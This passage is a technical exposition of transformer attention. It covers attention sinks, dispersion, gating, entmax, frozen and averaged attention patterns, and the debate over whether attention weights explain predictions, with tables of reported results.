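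*Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (Gabet, Boursier and Boyer, October 2026) shows a difference between the two methods on another task. It considers prompts of infinite length whose tokens are drawn independently from one distribution. If that distribution is a single Gaussian, the output of softmax attention is a linear function of the query plus a constant, so the softmax adds nothing. If it is a mixture of several Gaussian clusters, the query also determines how much each cluster contributes.

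Their denoising task has two clusters in at least two dimensions. The centres $m_1$ and $m_2$ are different but equally far from the origin, and both clusters have the same variance $\gamma^2$ in every direction. The model receives a point $z$ with added noise of variance $\xi^2$ and has to estimate the original point. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is

$$f^*(z) = s\,z + (1 - s)\big(\beta_1(z)\, m_1 + \beta_2(z)\, m_2\big), \qquad s = \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + \xi^2}$$

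where $s$ is the share of the variance within a cluster that does not come from noise, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the probabilities that the point came from each cluster. They are a softmax of scores that are linear in $z$, so the formula closely resembles an attention head. Take equally common clusters at (3, 0) and (0, 3), with $\gamma = 1$ and $\xi = 2$. For $z = (3, 0)$, the probability of the first cluster is 0.86 and the best estimate is (2.66, 0.34). For $z = (6, 0)$, the probability is 0.97 and the estimate is (3.54, 0.06), whereas a linear function would have given (5.32, 0.68).

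Two softmax heads compute this estimate exactly. One head is enough only if $\gamma^2 = \xi^2$, because a single value matrix has to scale both parts of the formula. Linear attention's error exceeds the optimum by a fixed margin at any depth. In an infinite prompt, its running matrix, averaged over the tokens, converges to a constant, so the output is linear in the query even when layers are stacked. In a two-dimensional test, gradient descent brought the two softmax heads close to the optimum.

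Gabet and colleagues also examine a task that doesn't need the softmax. If two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the best classifier is linear in the input, and a softmax head can represent it by cancelling its own nonlinear part. Real prompts are finite and their tokens are not independent, so these results show that one type of problem needs selection, but not how common that type is in language.

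### Constant patterns in pretrained models

The most direct experiment is to stop a trained model's attention patterns from varying with the input. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) did this with two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, encoder models that were widely used at the time. For each head, they averaged the attention patterns over a set of unlabelled texts and used that average for every input, so information still moved between positions, but in the same proportions for every text. They kept the rest of the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors for each of six English tasks.

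Replacing every pattern reduced the scores by 8 per cent on average. Replacing half of them, starting with the heads that seemed to depend least on the input, usually made little or no difference. The reduction varied widely between tasks, as the results for the smaller RoBERTa model show. In the last column, each token attends only to itself, so no information moves between positions.

| Task | Original patterns | Averaged patterns | Each token attends only to itself |
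|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Paraphrase detection | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Recognising names depends heavily on neighbouring words, but a fixed attention pattern supplies most of what the classifier needs. The score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical falls by a third with a fixed pattern. The small drop in the paraphrase detection score means little, because some of the altered models scored close to what a classifier would get by always choosing the more common answer.

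The averaged patterns help explain the results. In about 90 per cent of them, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40 per cent of the heads gave most of their weight to the special markers at the start and end of a text. A constant pattern can reproduce both behaviours. A plot of such a head's weights on one sentence contains little information about why the model classified that sentence as it did.

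The models lost much more at their original task of predicting masked words. Their log perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, started at around 2 and rose by 1 to 1.5. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models having specialised in that task, and note that the log perplexity of ELECTRA, which was trained with a different objective, rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was much worse at predicting masked words to begin with, so it had less room to get worse. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that predicting a specific word needs more information from particular places in the text than classifying a sentence does. The models that performed best with their original patterns also lost the most when the patterns became constant, so the 8 per cent figure for these early encoders may understate the effect in stronger models.

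### Training with frozen or random attention

A model trained with restricted attention from the start can adapt to the restriction. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained two such variants of a Llama-style transformer in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (first titled *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*). Frozen-QK keeps the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trains everything else. Its attention patterns still depend on the input, because the random matrices multiply residual stream vectors, and training can shape those vectors to produce useful scores. MixiT replaces each attention pattern with a random table of numbers that is the same for every text, so its patterns don't depend on the input at all.

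| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Memorising random pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Retrieval from up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
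| Wikipedia text, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text, log perplexity (lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

A transformer can still do the first five tasks when its attention pattern is random and fixed. In ten-digit addition, the layout is always the same, so the same positions matter in every example. The sentiment of a review depends largely on its words taken together, and almost any mixture of positions preserves that information.

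MixiT fails when the relevant position changes from one text to the next. In the retrieval task, the model receives a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and has to return the matching value. The right pair changes each time, so MixiT's fixed table of attention weights cannot favor it. Frozen-QK succeeds because its heads can still match content. Dong and colleagues found that it forms induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. They also proved that one layer of attention with random, frozen query and key matrices, followed by an MLP, can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier positions.

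In language modelling, the gaps between the models look smaller in log perplexity than in perplexity. Frozen-QK's perplexity was about 34 per cent higher than the standard model's on Wikipedia text and 12 per cent higher on web text. MixiT's was 2.6 times the standard model's on Wikipedia text and 2.8 times on web text. Most of MixiT's increase comes from removing input dependence, and a smaller part comes from not learning the query and key matrices.

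The perfect memorisation scores also don't reflect differences in capacity, because every model in that comparison was large enough to store all the pairs. In a harder test with smaller models, the standard transformer stored 2.98 bits per trained parameter, Frozen-QK 2.25 and MixiT 2.18. A variant with frozen MLP layers and normal attention stored only 1.13. Memorisation therefore relies mainly on the MLP layers, although learned attention adds to it.

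A task may benefit from learned attention even if a model still performs well on it with frozen attention matrices. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch on five tasks from the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of long sequences. They compared normal training with training that kept all the attention matrices, including the value and output matrices, at their random initialization. They then used self-pretraining on models with trainable attention, which first learned to reconstruct masked parts of the task's own inputs and then to predict the labels. This method uses no additional data.

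| Task | From scratch | From scratch, attention frozen | Self-pretraining first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images as pixel sequences | 0.503 | 0.535 | 0.72 |
| PathFinder, tracing paths in images | 0.672 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| ListOps, nested list operations | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Document retrieval | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Text classification | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

Freezing attention did no harm on four of the five tasks, but on PathFinder accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The other four tasks still benefit from learned attention, because the improvement from pretraining (third column) came largely through the attention layers. Training on labels alone had failed to find a useful attention pattern. On CIFAR-10, models that started with the pretrained attention matrices, normalisation parameters and embeddings reached 0.714, almost as high as with all the pretrained parameters. With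 pretrained MLP layers in place of the attention matrices, they reached only 0.495.

But what the attention layers learned in self-pretraining may not depend much on content. In a small synthetic task, Coser and colleagues traced the benefit to query and key matrices that turn positional information into a preference for nearby positions. That preference is the same for every input, so a constant pattern could provide much of the benefit, as the averaged patterns did in RoBERTa.

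## What follows from attention weights having to sum to one?

Softmax makes each query's weights sum to one across the available positions, even if none of them holds anything useful. One effect is the heavy weight on special markers in Hassid and colleagues' averaged attention patterns. The fixed sum also limits what a head can output and makes the size of each weight depend on the number of other tokens.

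### A head can only average

Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, each component of a head's output lies between the smallest and largest values of that component among the tokens' value vectors. In the three-token example, the value vectors were (0.1, 0), (0, 1) and (4, 3). No set of scores could have produced an output of (5, 3) or (0, 0). A head's output is close to zero only if the value vectors it averages are close to zero or cancel out.

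A weight also depends on the other scores in its row, so the same score can produce very different weights. Subtracting 10 from every score in the row changes none of the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores. An attention pattern can therefore look the same whether a query matches one key well or matches all of them badly, but one less badly than the rest.

### Repeated averaging makes positions alike

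Suppose three positions hold the numbers 0, 6 and 12, and each gives half its weight to itself and a quarter to each of the others. One round of averaging turns the numbers into 4.5, 6 and 7.5, and a second round into about 5.6, 6 and 6.4. The gap between the largest and the smallest shrinks from 12 to 3 to 0.75.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in *Attention Is Not All You Need* (2021) that a stack of attention layers with no residual stream and no MLP layers converges in this way until every position holds the same vector. They called this rank collapse, because a table with identical rows has rank one. The convergence speeds up because similar positions have similar keys, and similar keys receive nearly equal weights, which mix the positions even more thoroughly. In their bound, the distance from the collapsed state after a layer is proportional to the cube of the distance before it.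 If the constant is one, a distance of 0.5 falls to 0.125, then to about 0.002, and then to less than a hundred-millionth.

The residual stream prevents this collapse in real transformers, because each attention layer adds its average to a position's vector instead of replacing the vector. MLP layers also slow the collapse. A deep model still averages dozens of times, and too much averaging can blur the differences between positions.

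### Attention sinks

A model that generates text normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent ones. Predictions became far worse as soon as the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four of them restored the quality. These tokens have little to do with the text that follows, but many heads give them a large share of the weight. Xiao and colleagues named them attention sinks.

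In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a sink as a token that receives a large attention weight but carries little information. In decoder models, the sink is usually the first token and sometimes a full stop or line break. In BERT it is one of the special markers, and in image models it is often a patch of plain background. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token in a language model with 15 billion parameters received 46.7 per cent of all attention weight on average, and 83 per cent in one layer.

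The usual explanation is that a sink lets a head output almost nothing. If we add a fourth token to the three-token example, with a score of 8 and a value of (0, 0), it receives 99.6 per cent of the weight, and the head's output shrinks from (0.427, 0.515) to about (0.002, 0.002). If another token then appears with a score of 10, it receives 88 per cent of the weight and the head becomes active again. The sink's score works as a threshold that other tokens have to exceed. This requires the sink's value vector to be small, which it usually is in trained models.

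Researchers have found heads that behave like this. *Why Do LLMs Attend to the First Token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that attends in varied patterns on computer code but almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text.

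A small experiment also supports this explanation. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained the same softmax model in two ways. When it had to predict the next token at every position, 31.6 per cent of the attention weight went to the first token. When it had to predict only the answer to a final question, 4.9 per cent did, and the model answered about equally well. Much of the text was random, so most positions had nothing useful to attend to, and only the first kind of training required a prediction at those positions. The models had only about one million parameters, and the first token's share varied from 8.9 to 45.5 per cent between runs of the first kind, but even the lowest share was higher than in any of the three runs of the second kind.

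Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a deep model from the blurring that leads to rank collapse, because weight on the first token does not mix other positions together. This is compatible with the first explanation, since a head that does nothing also mixes nothing. But it emphasizes what sinks do for a deep stack of heads on every text, rather than for a single head on a particular text.

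Evidence on context length fits the second account less well. If sinks mainly guarded against mixing, models trained on longer texts should have more of them. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and measured the sink ratio, roughly the share of heads with a sink. The ratio was 46.3 per cent when the maximum training length was 1,024 tokens and 46.0 per cent when it was 4,096. When the training loss covered only positions from 1,024 to 4,096, the ratio fell to 13.0 per cent. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mostly help heads to predict from nearby words, by taking up weight that would otherwise go to distant ones.

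Training itself may also contribute to sinks. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) studies a model that consists only of trainable scores and values, with a single fixed target. Many sets of weights could solve the task, including evenly spread ones, but gradient training with a classification loss always ends with all the weight on one token. This happens because the effect of a score on the output is $a_k(v_k - o)$, so a token whose value is more useful than the current average gains score. A token with more weight also receives larger updates to its value, which makes it more useful still. With a squared-error loss, the gradients fade sooner and the concentration is only partial. The analysis leaves out most of a transformer, but it explains why the weight gathers on one token when several harmless ones could share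 it, which the other explanations assume.

### A task that forces a sink

Experiments with trained models cannot rule out a solution without sinks. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that one task has no such solution. Each input in this task begins with a marker that has no content, followed by tokens with random content, one of which is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker. At every other position, it must output zero.

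The proof for a single attention layer works by contradiction. Suppose the error is tiny, but at some ordinary position the head gives noticeable weight to a token with content. The output there has to be almost zero. By considering very short texts, Ran-Milo shows that the contributions of different tokens cannot cancel, so this token's value must itself be almost zero. The same must then hold for a range of random contents, including two that differ clearly. If each of these two is placed before a trigger, the correct averages differ, but the head cannot reproduce the difference because both values are almost zero, so the error cannot be tiny. A tiny error therefore requires the head to put nearly all its weight on the marker at every position except the trigger.

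In a model with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, Ran-Milo found strong sinks in some heads and none in others.

Models trained with ReLU attention learned the same task without a sink, putting almost no weight on the marker. ReLU attention replaces the exponential with a ReLU and divides by the number of positions instead of the sum of the weights, so when no score is positive, all the weights and the output are zero. The sink therefore comes from requiring the weights to sum to one, not from the task.

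The task contains only one token without content, so the theorem doesn't explain why real models put so much weight on the first token rather than, say, a comma. The task also requires an output of almost exactly zero, while a language model may still work well with a small unwanted contribution. But the theorem does predict which remedies will fail. Ran-Milo notes that the argument applies to any method in which the weights add up to more than some fixed minimum and no weight rises when another token is added to the row. Penalising weight on the first token changes neither condition, so for a task like this one the sink would have to reappear elsewhere.

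### Sinks and massive activations

Sink tokens often have massive activations, meaning that a few components of their residual stream are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. Because attention sinks and massive activations occur together, researchers long suspected that they were the same phenomenon.

Sun and colleagues traced how massive activations lead to attention sinks in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so every attention layer applies the same fixed linear map to it, whatever the text. This moves its vector towards a direction that one or two early MLP layers amplify enormously. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when they came first. These huge components stay in the residual stream until late layers cancel them. Until then, they dominate the vector's size, so normalisation shrinks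 the other components to almost nothing. The normalised vector is therefore nearly the same for every text, and so is its key, so a head can easily learn queries that match it.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar sequence in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. They find that massive activations originate in a single layer, the seventh in Qwen3-4B, and that sinks appear in the next layer. When they masked some of the components that normalisation amplifies most, the sinks weakened and the model's scores on several benchmarks improved slightly.

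These findings show how sinks arise in existing models, but not whether sinks can arise without massive activations. Sun and colleagues tested this by changing one part of a model's design or training at a time.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each component | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
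| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Heads with 8 components instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

Changing the normalisation removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks in place. Removing the early positions from the loss made the sinks much rarer, while the activations grew tenfold. Sinks and massive activations are therefore separate phenomena, which the standard arrangement of normalisation layers happens to link. The result for small heads suggests that a head also needs enough components to separate the sink's key from all the others.

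### Dispersion in long texts

The fixed sum also means that a relevant token's weight shrinks as more tokens are added, even if its score stays the same. Suppose one token scores 5 and all others score 0. The high-scoring token's exponential is about 148, and each of the others adds 1 to the denominator. Among 100 tokens, the high-scoring token gets a weight of 148/247, or about 0.60. Among 10,000 tokens, it gets about 0.015.

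More generally, if the highest and lowest scores in a row of $n$ tokens differ by at most $\Delta$, no weight can exceed

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

For fixed $\Delta$, this bound approaches zero as the text grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) named this effect dispersion in *Softmax Is Not Enough*. A trained model can't avoid dispersion by producing ever larger scores, because its matrices are fixed and normalisation limits the size of its vectors. The gap in the example would have to widen from 5 to 9.6 to keep a weight of 0.60 as the text grows from 100 to 10,000 tokens.

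Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dispersion in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to read a collection of documents and return the identifier of the one that answers a query. They used 256 documents at a time in training and up to 10,000, or about a million tokens, in testing. Because a head's output is a weighted sum, they could split the output of layer 19 into the part from the relevant document and the part from all the others.

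| Documents | Relevant document's share of the output | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, so it still added a large vector to the residual stream, but that vector now came almost entirely from irrelevant documents.

Dispersion explains part of this failure. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still gave the relevant document its highest score for 33 per cent of queries, which is more than the share the model answered correctly. With 10,000 documents, that figure fell to 8 per cent. Many heads no longer ranked the right document first, and changing the normalisation alone would not correct a wrong ranking.

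### Scaling the scores, and entmax

One remedy multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. The logarithm of 10,000 is twice that of 100, so if the factor is 1 at 100 tokens, it is 2 at 10,000. The score of 5 then becomes 10, and its weight at 10,000 tokens is 0.69 instead of 0.015. But a token still needs a lead of more than 4.6 to keep its weight from falling as the text grows. The weight of a token with a score of 2 falls from 0.069 at 100 tokens to 0.005 at 10,000, even with the factor.

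In Gollapudi and colleagues' test with 10,000 documents, a scaling of this kind raised the share of correct answers from 0.2 per cent to about 17 per cent. A conventional search system built on the same base model reached 20.2 per cent. Even with scaling, the relevant document received only 1.9 per cent of the attention weight in layer 19. Restricting the later layers to the 256 documents with the highest attention scores worked about as well, with 18.8 per cent of answers correct.

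They also tried adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, as OpenAI does in its gpt-oss models, but this raised the result only to 2.5 per cent. The constant acts like a sink with no value vector, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. This lets a head output nothing, but it doesn't restore the weight of a relevant token among thousands of others.

Entmax replaces the softmax with a function that can give weights of exactly zero. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019) introduced it in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. For a parameter $\alpha$ greater than 1, the weights are

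$$a_j = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha - 1)\,s_j - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

where the threshold $\tau$ takes whatever value makes them sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, entmax approaches the softmax. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.831, 0.169 and 0, compared with 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 under the softmax.

With the same $\alpha$, a token that leads all others by 2 or more receives the entire weight, so the token with a score of 5 gets a weight of 1 whether there are 100 tokens or 10,000. A token that leads by only 1, when all the others have equal scores, still gets a weight of at least 0.25, however long the text. The disadvantage is that a token with a weight of exactly zero also has a gradient of zero, so training cannot raise its score through that head on that text. Entmax doesn't remove the need for sinks either. Its weights still sum to one, and adding another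 token never raises them, so it meets both of Ran-Milo's conditions.

### Gated attention

A gate gives a head another way to output nothing while keeping the softmax. Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 designs, and the best multiplies each component of a head's average by a number between zero and one:

$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(W_G x_i)$$

Here $W_G$ is a trained matrix belonging to the head, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ is componentwise multiplication. The gate depends on the vector at the query's own position. If the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, whatever its attention pattern.

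The gate also makes the path from value to output nonlinear. An ordinary head's OV circuit is a single linear map, and a limited one, because everything has to pass through the head's small number of components. With the gate between the value and output matrices, a head's contribution becomes

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, W_O\, \text{diag}(g_i)\, W_V x_j, \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_G x_i)$$

and the map from a token to the output now changes with the position that receives it. Anyone who analyses such a model with a frozen pattern has to freeze the gate as well.

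Qiu and colleagues trained the variants below on 400 billion tokens. All are mixture-of-experts models, which here use only about 2.5 billion of their 15 billion parameters for each token.

| Gate | Average gate value | Weight on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One per component of each head | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
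| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values, before averaging | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| The same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The last row separates the gate's two functions, which are adding nonlinearity and switching a head off. A gate that never falls below 0.5 is still nonlinear, but it can't switch a head off. It brought nearly half of the improvement in perplexity and left the sink almost unchanged. A gate placed after the output matrix, where it does not separate the two linear maps, hardly improved perplexity. Sinks nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate, the gate depended on the query's position, and it could close. This is strong evidence that sinks let heads do nothing, because sinks largely disappeared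 once gates could switch heads off directly.

Removing the sinks made little difference at the lengths the models were trained for. On RULER, a set of long-text tests, a smaller gated model scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens and its ungated counterpart scored 79.5. After Qiu and colleagues extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7.

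### Do newer designs remove sinks?

Sun and colleagues repeated the gating experiment in their 7-billion-parameter models and got almost the same result. A gate for each component lowered the sink ratio from 46.0 to 4.5 per cent and barely changed perplexity. The ratio was 41.1 per cent with gates that depended only on a token's position, and 31.1 per cent with gates that depended only on its embedding.

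In September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues compared four designs to find out whether sinks also disappear in models like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts a million tokens. Of Kimi K3's 93 layers, 69 use a form of linear attention and 24 use gated softmax attention. The models in the comparison were much smaller, with eight layers, and were trained on texts of 96 tokens.

| Design | Weight on first token | Correct retrievals |
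|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 31.6% | 32.0% |
| Softmax with gate | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Mostly linear attention | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Mostly linear, with attention over earlier layers' outputs | 20.2% | 5.7% |

The gate's effect was much smaller than the variation between training runs, so Rizwan and colleagues call it inconclusive. Their gates averaged 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model. The gates had not learned to close, so this experiment doesn't contradict the larger ones, but it does show that including a gate is not enough.

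The two mostly linear models never learned the task, on which guessing would have given 8.3 per cent, so their lower weights on the first token are weak evidence about a working model. Their figures also average over only two softmax layers, because the linear layers have no attention weights that sum to one. A hybrid model can therefore appear to have few sinks partly because the calculation leaves out most of its layers. Rizwan and colleagues tested texts of up to 768 tokens and found no published sink measurements beyond 128,000, so it remains unknown whether gates still prevent sinks at a million tokens.

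### Reading an attention map

A bright column over the first token usually means the head is inactive on that text, not that the first token is important. Leaving out this column and rescaling the rest, as some plots do, can mislead more than keeping it. In the example with a sink, the three ordinary tokens have weights of 0.0025, 0.0009 and 0.0003. Rescaled to sum to one, they become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 again, and the plot looks the same as one for a fully active head. In a gated model, the complete map can mislead in the same way, because a token with a weight of 0.9 contributes little if the gate is almost closed.

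Weights from texts of different lengths are not directly comparable. In the dispersion example, the same score gives a weight of 0.60 in the shorter text and 0.015 in the longer one. The ratio between two weights in the same row is more stable, since its logarithm is the difference between their scores. In both texts the high-scoring token has 148 times the weight of any other token, so its score is 5 higher. Because the weights depend only on differences between scores, they don't show whether the best match was a good one.

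Small weights also matter collectively. In the text of 10,000 tokens, only the highest-scoring token would stand out on a heat map. The other 9,999 would look blank because their weights are about 0.0001 each, but together they account for 98.5 per cent of the weight.

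## Does a large attention weight mean that the word mattered?

In 2019, several research groups tested whether attention weights show why a model made its prediction, and reached conflicting conclusions. They disagreed partly about experimental results and partly about what counts as an explanation.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce convincing reasons for another model's predictions, whether or not those reasons affected the predictions.

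Human approval of an explanation is therefore not evidence that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because they would trust the correct predictions more, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can also do harm, for instance if a judge relies on it when considering a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. By this standard, Bahdanau and colleagues' plots of translated sentences were evidence only that attention weights are plausible explanations.

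Faithfulness is hard to test because there is no independent record of a model's reasoning to compare an explanation with. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on this subject, notes that the conclusions can vary between tasks and models, and that validating faithfulness is still an open problem.

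### Jain and Wallace's two criteria

The dispute began with Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which proposed two criteria that attention weights should meet if they faithfully explain predictions. A reply published the same year, Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), called them consistency and exclusivity:

- **Consistency:** the weights should agree with other measures of how important each word is.
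- **Exclusivity:** very different weights should lead to a different prediction. If they don't, they explain the original prediction equally well.

Jain and Wallace tested mainly bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs), in which one LSTM reads the text forwards and another backwards. Together they produce a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight, and a final layer makes a prediction from the weighted sum. Each text therefore has only one set of weights to interpret, unlike in a transformer.

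For comparison, they also trained models with an averaging encoder, which computes each word's vector from that word alone, whereas a word's vector in a BiLSTM can contain information from the whole text.

The tasks included judging whether film reviews were positive, sorting news articles by topic and detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. In others, the model answered questions about a text or decided whether one sentence followed from another.

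### The consistency test

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two measures of importance. The first was the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The second, leave-one-out, was how much the prediction changed when they deleted a word and ran the model again.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two measures rank every pair of words. τ is 1 if the measures agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. The table shows averages for some of the tasks, with a range where the results differed between classes.

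| Task | Average words | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
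| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

A value of 0.37 means that the weights and the gradients rank about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order, and 0.65 means about 82 per cent. Attention in the BiLSTM was therefore only loosely related to importance.

Jain and Wallace accepted that attention could agree less with gradients and leave-one-out on long texts, which contain many irrelevant words whose ranking by importance is mostly noise. But that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two measures generally agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with attention.

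The averaging encoder's high figures result partly from how the gradient test works. With fixed weights and no mixing between words, the gradient for a word is its attention weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the word's own vector. In a BiLSTM, a word also affects the prediction through the hidden states of other words, so its gradient depends on their weights too. But the averaging encoder's τ was also higher than the BiLSTM's under leave-one-out, which doesn't hold the weights fixed, by about 0.375 on average. This suggests that the BiLSTM's low figures come largely from the way it spreads information about each word across the text before the attention layer receives it.

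### The exclusivity test

For the exclusivity test, Jain and Wallace left the hidden states unchanged and replaced the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was often small, even when one word had originally received most of the weight.

They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the prediction. For classification, the predicted probabilities could change by at most 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that give weight to entirely different words. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

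One negative film review ends by calling the film "a waste of time". The model originally gave "waste" a large weight and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The adversarial weights emphasised "was" instead, and the probability stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading.

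The Diabetes task was an exception. When the model detected diabetes, shuffling the weights changed its prediction substantially, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words were strong evidence of the disease, so moving weight away from them removed that evidence. When the model did not detect diabetes, very different weights usually gave the same prediction.

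They also acknowledged two weaknesses in the test. The trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and a text can contain several good reasons for the same prediction.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the consistency experiments convincing and did not dispute them. They objected to the exclusivity experiments on two grounds.

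They first objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model that computes them. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the encoder and the final layer, so the weights are not settings that an experimenter can replace independently. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce such weights across a whole dataset.

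The second objection was that another set of weights giving the same answer does not make the original explanation false. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that "existence does not entail exclusivity" and regarded attention weights as one possible explanation. Alternative weights are easy to find in a binary classifier because the output is a single number and an average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust.

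They proposed four tests of their own and ran them on the binary classification tasks. In most of them, they measured performance with the F1 score. This score combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and a perfect model scores 1.

#### Uniform weights

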